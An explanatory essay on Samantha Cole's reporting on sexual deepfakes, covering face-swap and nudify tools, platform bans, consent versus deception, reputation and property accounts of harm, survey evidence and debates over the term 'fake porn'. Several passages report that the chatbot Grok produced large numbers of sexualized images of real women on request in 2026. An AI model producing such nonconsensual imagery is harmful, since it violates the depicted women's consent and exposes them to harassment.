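# Samantha Cole on Deepfakes, Consent and the Phrase "Fake Porn"

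## Cole's first reports on deepfakes, 2017 to early 2018

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. A sexual deepfake shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual scene. The journalist Samantha Cole broke the story of sexual deepfakes in December 2017 and still reports on them. Cole holds that their core harm is a violation of consent and bodily autonomy. Consent here means a person's permission for a particular use of their image or body, and bodily autonomy means a person's authority over what others do with their body and with recordings and likenesses of it. On this view, the harm reaches both the people whose faces appear in the videos and the porn performers whose bodies appear under those faces. Cole had not fully worked out this view when she began, and in her first reports much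 of it comes from the people she interviewed.

Cole wrote those reports for Motherboard, the science and technology outlet of the media company Vice. She covered sexuality, online culture, platforms and the adult industry there, according to Hachette Book Group's publisher biography, *Samantha Cole*. That may be why she went to porn performers as well as an AI researcher for a story about machine learning. Her first book, *How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex* (2022), is a history of sex online. Its subjects include consent and power, with deepfakes as one example, as Mother Jones' *The Sex Life of the Internet* noted. In August 2023, Cole and three former Motherboard colleagues, Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox, launched 404 Media, a technology publication that they own. They had left Vice after its sale in bankruptcy, TheWrap reported.

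### Whose images go into a sexual deepfake

Cole's first reports were about face swaps, videos that put one person's face on existing footage of another person's body. The target is the person whose face is added. The body performer, usually a porn performer, is the person in the original footage.

The man who made the first deepfakes explained to Cole how they worked. He collected hundreds of pictures of the target's face, generated millions of distorted versions, and used them to train a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples, to turn a distorted face back into the target's. He then gave the network someone else's face from a porn video. The network treated this face as another distorted picture of the target and turned it into the target's face, which went back over the original footage. The rest of the frame still showed a real person working in a scene that had taken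 place.

Nudify tools came later and work the other way round, keeping the target's face and making up the body. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, described the process on the radio programme Science Friday, in *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026). The software finds the person in a photograph, removes everything below the neck, and has an image generator fill the gap with a body that is naked or in a bikini. The head and background stay the same. The new body doesn't come from any single performer's footage, but the generator learned from large amounts of explicit material. Most of that material shows women, which is why, according to Farid, these tools usually fail on pictures of men.

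A face swap shows two people who could recognize themselves, while a nudified photograph shows one, though pictures of an unknown number of others were used in the training. Cole's claim about performers therefore applies most clearly to face swaps.

The two kinds also need different numbers of pictures. In 2017, hundreds of photographs of one face were easy to find for a film star but much harder to find for anyone else. Cole told Science Friday that making a deepfake had once taken a gaming computer, some coding skill and a free night, but that by January 2026 a person needed only a phone app and a single picture, perhaps from Instagram.

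### The article of 11 December 2017

The report that started the coverage opens with a video of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*, apparently having sex with her stepbrother. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*, explained that someone had laid an approximation of Gadot's face over a performer's in an existing, incest-themed porn video. The maker was a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes", and the whole genre took its name from him. He had posted others with the faces of Scarlett Johansson, Maisie Williams, Taylor Swift and Aubrey Plaza. (In *The year deepfakes went mainstream*, MIT Technology Review (2020) credited Cole with sounding the alarm but placed the discovery in 2018, a few weeks too late.)

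Cole wrote that the video would not fool anybody who looked closely, because a box sometimes showed around the face and the mouth did not quite fit the words. People had used Photoshop for years to put famous faces on naked bodies, but Cole was struck that one man had made this video by himself, with free software from Google and others and with pictures from image searches, stock photos and YouTube. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told her that an ordinary consumer graphics card could do the processing in hours. "This is no longer rocket science," he said. Cole then turned to people who are not famous. Users had uploaded 24 billion selfies to Google Photos in 2015 and 2016, and she wrote that it was easy to imagine an amateur programmer using such pictures to make a sex tape of someone they wanted to harass.

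Cole's article raises two worries without ranking them. One is about trust in video. She grouped the Gadot clip with an Adobe tool that could make people appear to say things they hadn't said and with Face2Face, a program that maps one person's facial movements onto another's. She wrote that the world was close to a point where faking a convincing video of somebody's words or actions would be "trivially easy", then added, "Even having sex." Champandard, who shared the worry about trust, expected that within a few months people would be unable to tell forgeries from real footage. He wanted a loud public debate, followed by research on detection and better internet policy.

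The other worry is about consent, and on this Cole mostly quotes porn performers. Grace Evangeline told her that performers were used to having their work shared on free video sites without their permission, but the fake videos struck her as different. "Creating fake sex scenes of celebrities takes away their consent," she said. Alia Janine, who had retired after 15 years in the industry, watched the Gadot video at Cole's request and found it "really disturbing". She saw it as men treating women as objects to manipulate, with "a complete lack of respect" for both the performers in the porn film and the actresses.

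Evangeline described the celebrities as the ones who had not consented, and mentioned performers only as people long used to piracy. Janine spoke of respect instead of consent, but she brought in the performers on screen and named them first. Together, the two quotations come close to the position Cole later took in a June 2018 essay for Vice. In December 2017, Cole's own comment on the point was limited to a question and one linking sentence, which said that "the violation of personal boundaries is troubling" even for people who work in front of a camera.

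Cole asked "deepfakes" whether he had thought about consent, revenge porn and blackmail while he developed the algorithm. He answered that any technology can be used with bad motives and that nobody can prevent it. He compared his work with the digital recreation of the actor Paul Walker, after Walker's death, for the film *Furious 7*, and said he saw nothing wrong with more average people taking up machine learning research. His answer dealt with what other people might someday do with the method and did not address consent, although he had already posted videos of five women without theirs.

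The article offers little evidence about harm, unsurprisingly for a first report on something a few weeks old. Neither performer appeared in the videos. Cole had contacted the actors' representatives but had not heard back by publication. The article does not name or quote the woman whose body is in the Gadot video.

### FakeApp and the move to private individuals

At first the clips circulated in r/CelebFakes, an existing Reddit forum for doctored celebrity photographs. Motherboard reported that fans set up a dedicated forum, r/deepfakes, in the weeks after it discovered the maker in December. Timothy Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department, dates the forum to 2 November 2017, before the article. Either way, the article brought wide attention, and the forum grew very fast afterward.

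In mid-January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, a desktop program that let people without programming skills make face swaps. Cole reported on it on 24 January, and Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018) summarised her report two days later. In the report, the program's maker told Motherboard that he eventually wanted users to be able to pick a video, download a ready-made network for a certain face, and swap it in "with the press of one button". By then, thousands of people were making the videos. The report also identified one body performer, Melanie Rios, as the woman under Jessica Alba's face. The same passage of the Sophos summary describes the woman under Daisy Ridley's face as "another porn performer" and the woman under Emma Watson's as "an actress".

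Trust remained a major theme in this second report. Deborah Johnson, an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, told Motherboard that the technology's availability to everyone was new, and that "the whole business of trust and reliability is undermined by this stuff."

Motherboard found people using FakeApp to make videos of women they knew, a use that had little to do with news or politics. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) reported that users collected a woman's pictures from her social media accounts, then used web apps to find a porn performer who resembled her. One man wrote in a chat room that he had taken hundreds of images from a classmate's Instagram and Facebook pages, according to IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes*, and another asked on Reddit for help with a video of his ex-girlfriend, of whom he had "a lot of good photos".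 The rules of r/deepfakes forbade the faces of people who were not celebrities, but they could not stop anyone from downloading the program and running it at home.

Some users tried to defend the hobby. A Reddit user named Gravity_Horse conceded that the videos were "derogatory, vulgar, and blindsiding to the women that deepfakes works on", but argued, as Sophos News recorded, that their spread would make revenge porn less effective. Once everybody knew that any video might be fake, a woman could dismiss even a real one: "If anything can be real, nothing is real." If he was right, this would answer the worry about deception in Cole's first article, since viewers would no longer believe what they saw. It would not answer the article's worry about consent, because neither the classmate from Instagram nor the performer has agreed to anything, whether or not anyone takes the video for real.

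Cole herself still moved between the two at this stage. In an interview of 3 February for NPR's *In An Era Of Fake News, Advancing Face-Swap Apps Blur More Lines* (2018), she said that making such a video of a private person was "definitely possible" with enough images, and that the average person had little legal recourse. She called celebrities and porn performers easy targets because so many pictures of them are public, then went directly on to politicians and the difficulty of sorting real from false "in an era of fake news". She did not mention in these remarks what anyone does with performers' bodies.

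### The platform bans of February 2018

Within about two weeks of the FakeApp report, most of the large sites that carried the videos had banned them. The chat service Discord closed servers devoted to them and told Business Insider that "non-consensual pornography warrants an instant shutdown". Gfycat, which hosted many of the short clips, followed. On 6 February Pornhub told Motherboard that it did not tolerate nonconsensual content, including "revenge porn, deepfakes or anything published without a person's consent or permission", as quoted in Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub*.

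Twitter gave the same reason for its ban. In Motherboard's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn*, Cole quoted the company's existing policy against intimate photos or videos that someone had "produced or distributed" without the subject's consent, and commented that deepfakes fall "solidly within that category". She had asked Twitter about one account that posted them, and the company suspended it within hours. Cole added that makers generally worked without permission from "the targets", by which she presumably meant the people whose faces they used. The policy's wording is broad enough to cover the porn performers too, though Cole did not discuss this. A performer consents to the production of a scene and to its release by the studio, but not to its distribution by someone who has put another woman's face on it.

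Pornhub, Twitter and Reddit all allowed pornography, so they could not object to the clips for being sexual. They objected to the lack of consent, not to fakery as such. Reddit closed r/deepfakes, which had about 90,000 subscribers, on 7 February. Its new rule covered sexual images "apparently created or posted without their permission, including depictions that have been faked", whether or not they were made with AI. According to Motherboard's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), Reddit also used this rule to close r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, where people had for years shared Photoshopped pictures made without AI. It left r/SFWdeepfakes open, where people used the same AI technique as r/deepfakes on clips with no sex in them.

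The timing of Reddit's ban supports the view of one Reddit user, quoted in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*, who thought it "quite clear" that the site had started to enforce its rules because of the attention on deepfakes and not out of its own morals. Reddit already had a rule against involuntary pornography while r/CelebFakes was running, and it had left Motherboard's requests for comment unanswered for 12 days before the Twitter ban.

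Enforcement was patchy too. In April 2018, The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* relayed a BuzzFeed finding that searching Pornhub for "deepfake" still returned more than 70 of the videos. By then, makers had moved to new Discord channels and their own websites. Mr. Deepfakes, the biggest of the dedicated sites, stayed up until May 2025. Its operators posted a notice saying it had closed because a service provider had cut it off and it had lost its data, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*.

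## Consent as the core harm

Four months after the platform bans, Cole published an essay in Vice, *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018), about what she thought most of the coverage had missed. In it, she herself expressed a view that her news reports had mostly left to the people she interviewed. She added to that view in January 2026, when people were using Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to digitally undress women on the social network X.

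### Cole's argument

Cole does not set the view out step by step, but it rests on four claims:

1. Nobody in the videos had agreed to this use of their images. Cole, who had watched hours of deepfakes for her reporting, wrote in Vice that the makers had spread these likenesses without the consent of either group of women, the porn performers or those whose faces they had added.
2. The practice grew out of men's sense of entitlement to women's bodies. In the same essay, Cole traced it to male-dominated forums where men already swapped explicit pictures of women and nobody challenged them.
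3. Sharing a synthetic sexual image is much like sharing a genuine one. In 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), Cole wrote that the behaviour is "not very different" from sharing pictures that someone took with a camera or stole from a private OnlyFans account.
4. People need to learn about consent and bodily autonomy. Cole named both on Science Friday that month, when she said that children should hear early on about "what is and isn't cool to do to other people's images".

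Cole's argument depends mostly on comparing deepfakes with genuine images. If sharing a deepfake is wrong for the same reason as sharing a stolen photograph, that reason can't be fakery, because the photograph is real. The obvious reason that applies to both is that the person shown did not consent. Cole does not state this last step, so it is a reconstruction, but it is hard to see why else she would make the comparison.

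Cole's 2018 remarks on consent and her 2026 comparison are both about sharing such pictures, though. She wrote that "we all agreed in 2017" that making them at all is "gross and weird", which is more a reaction than an argument.

Cole also complained in 2018 that the press had "blitzed straight past sex and consent" to fake news and fears of a forged video of Donald Trump launching nuclear weapons. Later counts of how people used the technology support her. *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, by the philosopher Claire Benn (2025), reports that the security company Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those put women's faces on porn performers. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the tech blog Security Hero that put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at 98%. Both figures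 predate the surge in still images made by chatbots. The New York Times reported that Grok alone made 1.8 million sexual deepfakes in nine days in January 2026, 41% of all the images it produced.

### Deception, reputation and property

In the 2018 essay, Cole describes the reactions of two women, neither of whom talked about consent. One, a minor YouTube celebrity, was close to tears as she explained that middle-school-aged viewers had come across the videos and asked whether it was really her. The other, a porn performer, asked about the property rights of people whose videos are stolen. So Cole's own reporting gives some support to rival views that the harm lies in fooling viewers, damaging a woman's reputation, or using someone else's material.

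In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron gave an early version of the deception account. She called a Motherboard headline, "We are truly fucked", spot-on and described the sex videos as "just the tip of the iceberg". Her larger worry was "truth decay", and she described a deepfake as "imitation designed to mislead and deceive". On an account like this, the main victims are the viewers and the public. But Citron also wrote that the videos undermine women's agency, reduce them to sexual objects and can wreck careers.

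Deception doesn't explain the harm well in the places where people shared the videos. Users went to r/deepfakes because they knew the videos were fake. Cole describes them also posting failed attempts, with faces glitched into "nightmare masks", so that others could learn from the mistakes. On X in 2026, users typed their requests to Grok in public replies to a woman's own photograph, where anyone could see both the original and the instruction. Hardly anyone reading those threads can have been fooled, though copies can circulate without that context.

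The reputation account at least makes the woman in the picture the victim. George (2024) argues in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* that sexual deepfakes are defamatory, meaning they make false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. George's leading example is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. In April 2018 someone used public photographs of Ayyub to make a pornographic video, which people shared tens of thousands of times. Strangers asked what she charged for sex, she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and she later said she had begun to censor herself. According to Mahr, few people believed the video was real. If so, the attack on Ayyub's standing did not depend on people believing it.

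A deeper difficulty is that the damage to reputation depends on other people thinking less of a woman because of sex. Benn points out that defamation requires a picture to show someone as depraved or ridiculous. A picture of child abuse does not show the child that way, yet it plainly wrongs the child. Cole came close to this point on Science Friday when she said that sexual deepfakes are useful to harassers because society looks down on women who control their own sexuality, especially sex workers. If that stigma disappeared, most of the damage to reputation would too, but the women in the videos still would not have consented.

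R Street Institute's *Selling AI-generated fake porn is (probably) a good way to get sued* treats the videos as a property violation, infringing the copyrights of both the porn performers and the celebrities whose publicity pictures go into them. This approach has a practical advantage, because a maker who sells videos leaves a payment trail, but it is a weak account of the harm. Copyright in a film or photograph often belongs to a studio or photographer who may not appear in it. If a maker bought a licence for every frame, he would have wronged no copyright owner, but the woman whose face he used would have the same complaint.

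### Four test cases

A typical sexual deepfake is wrong under all four accounts, so unusual cases are more useful for telling the accounts apart. The verdicts below are reconstructions based on the simplest form of each account.

| Case | Deception | Reputation | Property | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as fake | Little or no harm | Disputed | Wrong if the material is unlicensed | Wrong |
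| Made and never shared | No harm | No harm | Possibly wrong, because of the copying | Wrong, if making a sexual image needs permission |
| "Bikini" edit without nudity | Harm only if viewers believe it | Depends on who sees it | Wrong if the photograph is unlicensed | Wrong, if the edit is sexual |
| Agreed to by its subject | Harm if someone passes it off as real | Little or no complaint | No harm if the owners agree | No wrong to anyone who agreed |

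If the harm of deepfakes is deception, labeling them "fake" ought to remove most of it. Aasha Shaik, one of the critics whom George answers, thinks a label would also defeat a defamation claim, since makers could put the word in the title. Shaik concludes that defamation misses "the actual point, which is the violation of consent". George replies that viewers learn from a label only how someone made the video, while the picture still looks exactly like the woman having sex and leaves her no way to disown it. Ayyub's experience gives this reply some support. But the harm George describes depends little on viewers believing something false, and falsity is supposed to be what makes a statement defamatory.

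In Cole's view, the label changes nothing because a word in a title does not get anybody's permission. Ordinary people also seem to think that labels don't make sexual deepfakes less harmful. *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Kugler and Pace in which labelling a deepfake as fake reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual videos but not in sexual ones.

#### Made and never shared

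A sexual deepfake that its maker never shares deceives nobody and damages nobody's reputation. If it is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason. Cole's phrase "gross and weird" doesn't give that reason, but Benn offers an argument for one.

Benn starts with genuine recordings. Consent to sex does not include consent to being recorded, so secretly filming a couple in an Airbnb wrongs them even if the sex was consensual. A sexual image therefore needs separate consent. Benn then argues that an image can be of somebody in two ways. It may look like her, or it may have a "material connection" to her because it began as a photographic record of her body. A blurred photograph of someone's feet is still of her, even if she could not recognize the feet as her own.

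Editing does not remove these connections. Victorian studios routinely slimmed waists and removed freckles, and phone filters now alter a picture before any original exists, so Benn sees no sharp line between photographs and doctored images where permission could stop being necessary. Benn then argues that adding sexual material to an ordinary picture turns it into pornography, which needs the same permission as any other pornography of that person, whether or not anyone else ever sees it.

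Some people will find this too strict, since nobody needs permission for a sexual fantasy. One person in the survey by Brigham and colleagues disliked the idea of a stranger making such a video but added that they could not stop the stranger from fantasizing or drawing a picture. Benn's argument supports a partial reply, that a fantasy neither produces an image nor alters a photograph. This reply works less well for drawings, because Benn thinks even a wholly synthetic picture can wrong someone if its maker means her to be recognizable, and a careful drawing might be such a picture.

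Brigham and colleagues' survey of 315 people in the United States, recruited through the research site Prolific, is the best evidence here on what people object to. Each respondent read three of 18 scenarios in which somebody made an AI video of them without their knowledge. The scenarios varied the maker (an intimate partner or a stranger), the content (a sexual act, a sport, or the respondent saying something) and the purpose (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Respondents rated how acceptable it was to make the video, share it privately, post it publicly, reshare it, or look for it.

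In the median scenario, about 90% of respondents found making the video unacceptable, and about 94% objected to each kind of sharing. Objections depended heavily on the video's content. Among the sexual scenarios, respondents objected least to a partner making the video for sexual pleasure, but 82% still found that unacceptable. Only 32% objected when a partner, for entertainment, made a video of them playing a sport. Men were more accepting of making these videos than other respondents were.

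Lack of consent was the most common reason respondents gave for objecting to a video's creation. This supports Cole's argument, but every scenario told respondents they had not known about the video, which raised the issue of consent from the start. Some had other concerns. One feared that a sexual video would tarnish their image in society, and another thought a partner's video was fine "as long as it doesn't get shared".

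The answers about looking for videos fit poorly with the view that the core harm is the lack of consent. Someone who seeks out a nonconsensual video takes part in a use that its target never allowed, yet in the median scenario only 53% of respondents found this unacceptable. Respondents were stricter about sexual videos, but they still judged looking for one less harshly than making one.

There may also be less agreement about making them than Cole's "we all agreed" suggests. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake porn sites are going offline (re-air) (Lock and Code S07E12)* (2026) reports the security company's own finding that one in three people who use AI every day think it is okay to generate pornography of people without their consent. That question was about other people, while Brigham and colleagues asked respondents to imagine themselves as the target, and people may well be more accepting when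 the target is someone else.

#### The bikini edit

Many of the Grok pictures contained no nudity. On Science Friday, Cole described users replying to women's holiday selfies with orders to put them in a "clear tape bikini" or make them bend over. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) mentions women in bikinis, tied up, gagged or covered in blood. Cole grouped "semi-nude" images with nude ones in her January essay, and the consent account can explain why, as long as it does not define a sexual image by how much skin it shows.

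Benn avoids this by borrowing a definition from the philosopher Michael Rea. A picture is pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. Rea's example is a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe that would be pornography in *Hustler* but was not in *Life*. By this test, a clear-tape edit made to order for strangers on X probably counts, and the holiday selfie it came from does not.

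The case also shows that lack of permission can't be enough by itself to make an altered image wrong. People often alter pictures of their friends without asking, and two thirds of those who read about the partner's sports video did not call it unacceptable. The consent account also needs the premise that sexual uses of someone's image require specific permission, which Benn states outright and Cole seems to assume.

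#### The agreed deepfake

In August 2018 the porn studio Naughty America proposed to sell custom deepfakes. According to Fast Company's *An Adult Film Company Wants To Put Users Into Deepfake Porn* (2018), the studio could put a customer or a couple into a scene with a favourite performer. Its chief executive, Andreas Hronopoulos, thought the technique had a lot of potential for the industry as long as the clips were made for personal satisfaction and not to humiliate someone else.

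On the consent account, a deepfake made for a customer wrongs neither the customer nor the performer if both have agreed to it. Their agreement covers only that video and that use, so the customer would need to ask the performer again before posting a private clip online. On the deception account, there is still a wrong if the customer tells friends that the scene really happened, because the friends would be fooled even though everyone on screen had agreed.

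This verdict is a reconstruction of Cole's view, but it fits her writing in Vice, where she was willing to discuss "ethical uses of artificial intelligence" once people had acknowledged how deepfakes began. Benn also accepts that some deepfakes of consenting adults may wrong nobody they depict, but a child can never give the required consent.

### Is consent too narrow?

Almost everyone who uploads a photograph has accepted terms that give a company rights over it, and Benn considers whether accepting them could also count as consent to pornography made from the photograph. One objection is that few users understand the terms or can realistically refuse them. Another is that sexual consent has stricter rules than other kinds. A relative can agree to surgery for an unconscious patient but can't agree to sex on the patient's behalf, and similarly nobody can give open-ended consent to sexual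 images by ticking a box. Cole's idea of consent as permission for a particular use supports the same conclusion, since a woman who posts a selfie on X has given people permission to look at it, not to make pornography from it.

In *From Consent to Control*, Shannon Stall, a law student at Washington University, argues that consent is often moot because most targets learn about a deepfake only after someone has made it. Instead of one-time permission, Stall proposes that people keep continuous control over their digital likeness, even after posting a picture. A platform might then have to remove a reported deepfake unless its creator could prove they had permission, so the target would not have to prove otherwise.

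This is unconvincing as a criticism of consent. A couple filmed by a hidden camera never had a chance to refuse either, and that is a large part of what is wrong with the filming. Stall's own rule also depends on consent, since it asks whether the creator had permission. But the proposal about proof adds to Cole's argument, which explains why using somebody's image without asking is wrong but doesn't settle who should have to prove what when a platform receives a complaint. Stall anticipates the objection that people could use control over their likeness to suppress satire, and answers that the framework would apply narrowly to sexual deepfakes, which hardly anyone makes as satire.

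Mahr, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, makes the more serious criticism, which is that laws built on consent treat each deepfake as a wrong between two people. The target has to identify an anonymous maker and go through a costly case, while the platforms that spread the pictures and profit from them get little attention. Mahr sees sexual deepfakes as part of a long history of men using images to control women, which individual lawsuits can't do much about. Yet Mahr agrees with Cole that deception is not the main harm. Mahr keeps consent as the standard but objects to stopping at individual consent, and ends by proposing a "consent-centered" framework with duties for platforms, technical safeguards and support for victims.

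Cole also treats deepfakes as a social problem, which answers the charge of individualism, although she was not responding to Mahr. Half of her 2018 argument is about entitlement, which she describes as something groups of men build up together in forums where "users feed off one another". She called deepfakes "symptomatic of something else going on socially" on Science Friday, and asked why Apple still carried Grok in its app store when it is so strict about other sexual apps. In 404 Media's *New Podcast Alert*, which introduces a CBC series she hosted, she traced the practice back through decades of "cultural and technological standards" to Usenet groups that circulated fake celebrity nudes in the 1990s.

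On one reconstruction, the lack of consent explains what is wrong with each deepfake, and men's sense of entitlement to women's bodies explains why there are so many deepfakes and why most show women. Cole told Science Friday that the Grok pictures make women think twice before posting a photograph. That includes women whom nobody has targeted. Their loss is hard to describe as a violation of their consent, because no one has used their images without permission, but it makes sense as the effect of men treating any woman's picture as available. Men can be targets too, and Brigham and colleagues cite a ten-country study in which men reported more victimization than women did. The lack of consent explains what is wrong with a sexual deepfake of a man, but entitlement to women's bodies does not.

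## The phrase "fake porn" and its alternatives

Cole has written far more about consent than about vocabulary. The headline of her first report used the words "fake porn", and she does not object to them in her 2018 essay or in her interviews with Science Friday and the magazine Electric Literature. The closest she comes to objecting is a weary aside in her January 2026 essay for 404 Media, about writing on "nonconsensual synthetic imagery" before there were "half a dozen different acronyms for it". Any critique of "fake porn" attributed to Cole is therefore an inference, drawn partly from the words she uses and partly from other people's arguments.

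### Cole's wording since 2017

In December 2017, Cole described "fake celebrity porn", meaning Photoshopped nudes of famous women, as an old genre with devoted fans, and treated the Gal Gadot video as its latest form. She did not invent the phrase "fake porn"; her "AI-assisted fake porn" added the new technique to the old name. She used "AI-generated fake porn" in two more Motherboard headlines, in January and February 2018. The February headline was about Pornhub's ban and included the company's view that the videos were non-consensual.

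By June 2018 Cole was looking for a stronger term. Her Vice essay used "Frankenporn" and "algorithmically weaponized revenge porn", although it also used "fake porn enthusiast". "Revenge porn" conveyed that the videos hurt someone, but it fit poorly because the man who made the Gadot video had no known grievance against Gadot or the performer. In *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* (2019), Cole reported on DeepNude, an early nudify tool. The headline and the line beneath it did not use "porn" and included the phrase "claiming ownership over women's bodies". But DeepNude made nude pictures, not sex scenes, so "porn" was a less obvious word for its output anyway.

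Cole used "nonconsensual" again in her 2022 book, in the phrase "nonconsensual, face-swapped porn". In Kaul Padte's interview, *A History of How the Internet Shaped Our Sex Lives*, she said "nonconsensual porn" and, a few sentences later, "nonconsensual, sexual deepfakes". At the South by Southwest festival in March 2023, she said that most deepfakes online were "the abusive non-consensual kind", according to Giddy's *Between the Pages*.

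Her stories since then use "abuse" more often. In May 2025 she still wrote "nonconsensual deepfake porn" about the site Mr. Deepfakes. A few months later, the summary 404 Media ran with her story on a new Michigan law included the phrase "AI-generated nonconsensual abuse imagery of a real person". "Deepfake harassment" appears in that story and in the title of 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, from the same year. "Nonconsensual synthetic imagery" appeared in January 2026. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (2026), published that September, opens with "abusive, sexually explicit deepfakes".

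Cole was still using the word "porn" in 2026, though the work described above suggests she was gradually giving it up. That year she hosted *Understood: Deepfake Porn Empire*, a four-part podcast for the Canadian broadcaster CBC. The first episode, "The Dawn of Fake Porn", covers the fake celebrity nudes of the 1990s. In the second, a woman named Taylor, who found AI images of herself while at university, looks for the man responsible, discovers his other targets, and traces the trail to the site Mr. Deepfakes. The last two follow the journalists who tracked down the person behind the site. When Cole announced the series on 404 Media, she described the site's contents as "AI-generated abuse imagery" and, in the next paragraph, used the phrase "non-consensual deepfake porn".

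The title may not have been her choice. Cole hosted an earlier CBC season called *The Pornhub Empire*, so *Deepfake Porn Empire* looks like a sequel's name. The blurb for CBC's *Understood* also describes an industry "built on stolen faces" without mentioning the performers' bodies, an omission Cole herself complained about to Kaul Padte. Titles at 404 Media are harder to attribute to someone else, because Cole partly owns it. Her conversation there with Kolina Koltai, who investigates deepfake sites for the research group Bellingcat, has two titles. The web page is titled *Unmasking Deepfakes Kingpins (with Kolina Koltai)* and describes the subject as "synthetic abuse imagery sites", while the premium audio feed lists the conversation as *Exposing the People Behind Deepfake Porn Sites with Bellingcat Investigator Kolina Koltai*.

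Cole's choice of adjective has changed more consistently than her choice of noun. Since her 2022 book, she has usually put "nonconsensual" or "abusive" before whatever noun she uses, including "porn". When she leaves the adjective out, it is mostly in titles, where space is short. This suggests that she objects less to the word "porn" than to leaving out consent.

### The word "fake"

"Fake" is accurate in one important way, because the target did not do what the video shows, and that may be the first thing she wants people to know. The YouTube celebrity whose young viewers asked if it was really her needed a quick way to answer no. Some of the more careful terms don't make clear that the images are fake. A headline about "nonconsensual intimate images" of an actress could easily make readers think somebody had leaked real photographs of her.

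The phrase "fake porn" is misleading because it suggests that the video is not porn, as a fake gun is not a gun. A face-swapped porn video is footage of a real performer having sex on camera, and only the face has been changed. A lawyer told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that numerous clients had contacted him over the years to report "This is my body on so-and-so". The bodies they recognized were real, and even a nudified photograph shows a real woman's face.

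The word "fake" may also lead people to underestimate the harm done. Victoria Rousay studied 58 survivors for a 2023 Harvard thesis. George reports that one of them lost her job after her employer saw the video, even though it was fake, and that all 58 removed or censored some of what they had online. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026), Anne Craanen, who researches gender-based violence at the institute, calls such effects "embodied harms", meaning real physiological and psychological damage. Sophie Compton, who made the film *Another Body* about a deepfake case, told Service95 that things that happen online "are felt in real bodies".

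The word "deepfake" has the same problem, since it still contains "fake", and it also repeats the first maker's username. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, calls it the most widely recognised term but one with "a complicated past". The 19th (2024), an American news site that covers gender and politics, objects that the word obscures "the exploitation at both ends", because deepfake makers also alter and distribute the performers' bodies without permission. Cole sees the harm in much the same way, but she has almost always used the word "deepfake".

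### The word "porn"

The 19th objects mainly to the word "porn". Its article defines pornography as consensual adult entertainment and concludes that sexual images made or shared without consent are not pornography. Sophie Maddocks, who studies image-based abuse at the University of Pennsylvania, told the site that the word sounds titillating. She did not want the images to come across as "a sexual product that someone can enjoy". Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, worried that the label makes it seem as though "platforms or performers are complicit". Norma Buster, who works for a victims' rights law firm and has done online sex work herself, wants language that does not stigmatize people in the industry, because they can be victims of the same abuse.

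Whether "porn" implies consent depends on the definition. Rea's, which Benn borrows, depends on how the audience will use a picture and leaves consent out. Benn therefore writes "deepfake pornography" and asks separately when it wrongs the person depicted. If The 19th's definition were right, "nonconsensual porn" would be a contradiction, yet Cole has used that phrase without any sign of discomfort. Ordinary usage supports Benn's view, since nobody who hears "revenge porn" supposes that the woman agreed to it.

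So the objection about consent is weaker than it looks. Stabile's point about blame does not depend on a definition, and it matters more for Cole, who thinks stigma against sex workers is part of what makes sexual deepfakes hurtful. But his point is a claim about how readers react, and the people The 19th interviewed spoke from experience and cited no tests of it.

Campaigners have a precedent in the move away from the term "child pornography." Yiota Souras, of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, told The 19th that the term made children sound like willing participants and affected how police, juries and doctors saw the crime. In June 2024 Congress adopted "child sexual abuse material" when it reauthorized the center, and ten states had changed the wording of their laws in the previous two years.

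Face swaps are only partly comparable to pictures of child abuse, which Souras calls "crime scene photos" because the camera recorded the crime. In a face swap, the camera normally recorded adults doing lawful paid work, and the wrong came later, when someone edited the footage. If a journalist calls the result "abuse imagery", some readers will think the scene itself shows abuse. That would attach to the performer's work the stigma that Stabile and Buster want to avoid.

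### Sexual deepfakes, NCII and image-based sexual abuse

The alternatives differ most in what they cover. NCII, short for nonconsensual intimate imagery, means sexual images made or shared without the permission of the person shown, whether somebody filmed, stole or generated them. The table shows how each term, in its usual sense, applies to some cases that are hard to classify.

| Term | A deepfake its subject agreed to | A stolen nude photograph | A sexualized edit without nudity | AI erotica showing nobody real |
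|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake porn | Covered | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| Sexual deepfake | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if the scene is sexual | Not covered |
| NCII | Not covered | Covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
| Image-based sexual abuse | Not covered | Covered | Covered, if it counts as abuse | Not covered |

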